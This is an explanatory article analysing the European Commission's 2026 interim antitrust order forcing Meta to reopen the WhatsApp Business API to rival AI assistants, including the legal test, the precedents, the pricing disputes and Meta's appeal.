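The Commission takes almost four years on average to investigate whether a company has broken EU competition rules, according to a study for its competition department that Kirkwood (2026) cites in *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU's Competition Law*. Court challenges can add years. The Commission began investigating Google's comparison-shopping service in 2010 and reached a decision in 2017, which Google fought in court until 2024. A start-up shut out of WhatsApp could easily fail in that time. The Commission therefore ordered Meta to readmit rival assistants while it continued investigating whether removing them was illegal.

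### The two conditions

Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003 allows such an order only if the Commission finds an infringement at first sight and shows that the case is urgent because of the risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. The Commission based its finding against Meta on the refusal-of-access theory, which it applied to the October ban and then to the fee that replaced it.

Harm is irreparable if a final decision could not undo it. In 2029 the Commission could fine Meta and make it reopen the API, but it could not revive a company that had closed or bring back users who had settled on another assistant. In its February press release, *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures to reverse exclusion* (2026), the Commission warned that the ban could make it harder for rivals to enter the market or grow, and could permanently marginalise smaller ones.

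By June the European Commission's argument was more about timing. It called this a "key moment" for AI assistants, and Ribera said that without an order the market "could have tipped" before the investigation ended. A market tips when so many customers settle on one product that competitors can't realistically catch up, even after the original obstacle is gone.

The Commission did not have to show that a particular rival was about to collapse. Steptoe notes that in its earlier case against the chipmaker Broadcom, the Commission considered that interim measures could also prevent harm that builds up gradually.

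An interim order must also be proportionate, so its burden on the company has to be reasonable given the harm the order prevents. Ribera argued that it was, because Meta only had to return to its earlier practice. The test for interim orders has a reputation for being very hard to meet. Kirkwood cites a review of EU antitrust enforcement in which several interviewees, including a Commission case manager, called the standard of serious and irreparable harm excessively burdensome.

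### From February to June

The Commission sent its first Statement of Objections on 9 February 2026, two months after opening the case. (Ribera's June speech gives the date as 6 March, but that would be after Meta had replied.) Meta then had the right to examine the Commission's file, reply in writing and ask for a hearing before Commission and national officials.

Meta replied on 2 March and replaced the ban with a fee on 4 March. The Commission then had to explain why the fee was also a problem and let Meta respond again, because its original objections described a policy Meta had dropped. It issued a supplementary Statement of Objections covering the fee on 15 April, the day it extended the case to Italy. The hearing took place on 5 May, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026), and the decision followed on 9 June.

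The Commission took four months to go from its first objections to an order, which is quick by its standards but slow for an emergency. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, it follows largely the same steps for interim measures as for a full infringement case. In February the firm expected the Commission to propose changes to Regulation 1/2003 later in the year. It thought these might shorten the procedure, perhaps by letting the Commission rely on written arguments alone in very urgent cases, but were unlikely to lower the standard of harm by much.

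Meta stopped charging AI providers in the EEA on 13 May, eight days after the hearing, but it had promised only a month of free access. The Commission issued its order a few days before Meta could have started charging again.

### What Meta has to do

The order requires Meta to give general-purpose assistants access to the WhatsApp Business API on the terms that applied before 15 October 2025. Those terms include free replies to users, according to MLex's summary of the full decision, which the Commission published on 20 October 2026.

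Meta had five working days to comply, until about 16 June. The order covers new assistants as well as those Meta had removed. Ribera said she hoped many of Europe's roughly 6,700 AI start-ups would take advantage of it. But the order does not give rival assistants a place in WhatsApp's search bar or on its main screen, where Meta AI remains.

Meta must keep access open until the Commission's final decision, or until June 2029 if there is no decision by then. Regulation 1/2003 requires interim measures to have a fixed duration, although the Commission can renew them if necessary. It may need to renew this order, because an investigation of average length that began in December 2025 would end in late 2029, a few months after the order expires.

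If Meta disobeys the order, intentionally or through negligence, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its total turnover in the previous business year. The maximum would be about €15 billion if based on its 2024 revenue. The Commission can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until Meta complies, the same ceiling as in the Italian order. It could fine Meta separately if it eventually finds an abuse.

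### IMS Health and Broadcom

The Commission has had the power to order interim measures since a 1980 court ruling called *Camera Care*, but it has rarely used it. Its 2001 order against IMS Health, a company that sold data on medicine sales, went badly.

IMS reported German sales using a map that divided the country into 1,860 zones. Drug companies had organised their own work around these zones, and IMS's competitors said they could not sell data arranged in any other way. The Commission ordered IMS to license the map to these competitors. According to Steptoe, the EU court suspended the order within a few months, finding that the Commission's legal reasoning was seriously open to doubt and that the harm was not irreparable. The Commission later withdrew the order. Houthoff thinks this experience is probably part of why the Commission waited nearly two decades to try again.

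That was in 2019, when it ordered Broadcom to stop applying exclusivity clauses in contracts with six major customers that made or supplied television set-top boxes and modems. Broadcom settled about a year later and promised to suspend such arrangements for seven years, PPC Land reports. Because the settlement came before any court had ruled on the order, the Commission can cite the case as a success but would get little legal support from it in court.

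A misprint in the June press release dates the Broadcom decision to 2009. This probably explains why some reports, such as The US News' *Meta told to give competing AI chatbots WhatsApp access*, called the Meta order the first in 17 years, although the gap was less than seven years.

The order makes Meta, like IMS, share something it owns with its competitors, which is a bigger intrusion than telling Broadcom to drop a contract clause. But Meta had let assistants use the API for two and a half years, whereas IMS had never licensed its map to the rivals who wanted it, so the Meta order is easier to defend as a return to normal. It is harder to defend on price, because IMS would have received royalties and Meta receives nothing for ordinary replies.

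### Was the harm really irreparable?

Steptoe expects Meta to argue in court that there was no urgency, or no risk that the market would tip. The Commission's tipping argument looks like the weaker part of its case. Messaging apps tip because people need to use the same app as their friends, but someone who uses ChatGPT loses little if everyone else prefers Luzia.

WhatsApp alone seems unlikely to tip the whole market to Meta AI within three years. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were already very large when Meta closed WhatsApp to rivals, and few Italians were using Meta AI on WhatsApp each day. Remembered conversations and extra user data could still give Meta AI an edge.

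The risk to smaller companies such as Poke and Luzia is easier to believe, although ChatGPT and Gemini would still compete with Meta AI if those companies disappeared.

Meta also disputes WhatsApp's importance, saying in February that the Commission "incorrectly assumes the WhatsApp Business API is a key distribution channel" for chatbots. Kirkwood notes that OpenAI had reported 50 million people using ChatGPT through WhatsApp. That is a lot of people to lose, but they were a small part of ChatGPT's audience, and the number doesn't show how many would have used ChatGPT without WhatsApp.

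Another doubt is whether the order was urgent if rivals could already use WhatsApp for free. Meta had offered a month of free access before the order came, and Crofts (2026), in *Meta gets EU interim injunction to keep WhatsApp open for AI bots*, notes that Meta had paused its new policy by then.

The timing of rivals' return to WhatsApp suggests that the Commission ordered free access because they needed assurance that it would last. Poke announced its return in Europe on 11 June, two days after the order and almost a month after Meta had stopped charging. ChatGPT came back in July. Other things may have delayed them, but a company has little reason to rebuild a service and win back users if access could become expensive again within weeks. The binding order gave them free access for up to three years.

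The return of both assistants also helps Meta's case a little, because they survived the months when they were banned or had to pay, though a start-up might not have survived until 2029.

### Who pays for free access?

Meta's main public objection is that European businesses are subsidising OpenAI and other very large companies. That objection has had a stronger basis since 1 October, when Meta began charging European businesses for replies.

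A small shop may pay nothing under the new charge, because each business phone number gets 1,000 free replies a month, according to Meta's *Pricing on the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026). An AI assistant that sent each user ten messages a day would use up this allowance with four users. The exemption for AI providers in the EEA is therefore worth far more to OpenAI than the allowance is to most businesses, and a European airline with a busy support line has some reason to complain.

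This still isn't much of a subsidy. A subsidy would mean that other businesses pay more because the assistants pay nothing, but the European order is unlikely to be the reason for the October charge. Meta introduced the charge worldwide, including in the United States and India, where it does not allow rival assistants on WhatsApp at all.

Meta's better argument is that access did not have to be free. Ferrari and Crofts (2026) report in *Poke available again on WhatsApp in Europe after EU action* that Poke's developer was open to "reasonable" charges and preferred a price per user to a price per message. A modest fee might have protected competition at less cost to Meta.

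To set a fee, the Commission would have needed to study Meta's costs and the providers' finances, which is slow work for an urgent procedure. If it had left the price to Meta, Meta might have imposed its own per-message charge, as it did in Italy. Going back to the old terms avoided the need to set a fee. But Meta's objection becomes stronger the longer the order lasts, because the assistants keep paying nothing while Meta can keep raising the price for everyone else.

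### Why not use the Digital Markets Act?

WhatsApp is already subject to the Digital Markets Act. The Commission used that law five weeks later, on 16 July 2026, to order Google to give rival AI assistants the same access to Android phone features as Google's own AI services, according to *Reaching tipping point*, an analysis by the law firm Hausfeld.

Hausfeld suggests the Commission may have chosen antitrust law for Meta because the apparent infringement was serious and the matter was urgent. The deadlines fit this explanation, since Google has until August 2027 to make most of its changes, while Meta had five working days.

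Urgency can't be the whole explanation, though, because Article 24 of the DMA also allows interim measures. A more convincing reason is that no DMA duty fits Meta's ban. The Commission can use those measures only against an apparent breach of a listed duty, as Steptoe points out. The Android decision could build on a duty to open up operating system features, but WhatsApp is not an operating system.

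### The appeal and the return of rival assistants

Meta said on the day of the order that it would appeal, and it appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp* (Ferrari and Hirst, 2026) described the case as a test of the Commission's rare use of interim measures.

An appeal does not suspend an order, so Meta would have to ask the court separately for a suspension and show, among other things, that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm while waiting for a judgment. Neither Slaughter and May nor Ferrari and Hirst mention such a request. Meta would probably struggle to win a suspension, because its losses under the order are mostly financial and EU courts rarely treat purely financial losses as irreparable. In Brazil, a federal court suspended a similar order in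 January, soon after the competition authority issued it, Norton Rose Fulbright reports. Brazil was still among the countries where Meta had to admit assistants by March, although Meta charges them there.

In Europe, Meta appears to be complying. Its developer page still listed replies from AI providers as free throughout the EEA in October.

ChatGPT returned on 13 July, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe*. People can message it without an OpenAI account, send it pictures and voice messages, and ask it to create images. They can also link an existing ChatGPT account, which carries their message history across. Linking accounts would make it easier to keep using ChatGPT elsewhere if Meta won its appeal and closed WhatsApp to rivals again.

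It is unclear whether Copilot and Perplexity have also returned to WhatsApp. ChatGPT has returned only in the EEA. Access depends on the country code of a person's WhatsApp number, according to OpenAI's help page *1-800-ChatGPT*, so someone with a Spanish number can use it but someone with a British number cannot.
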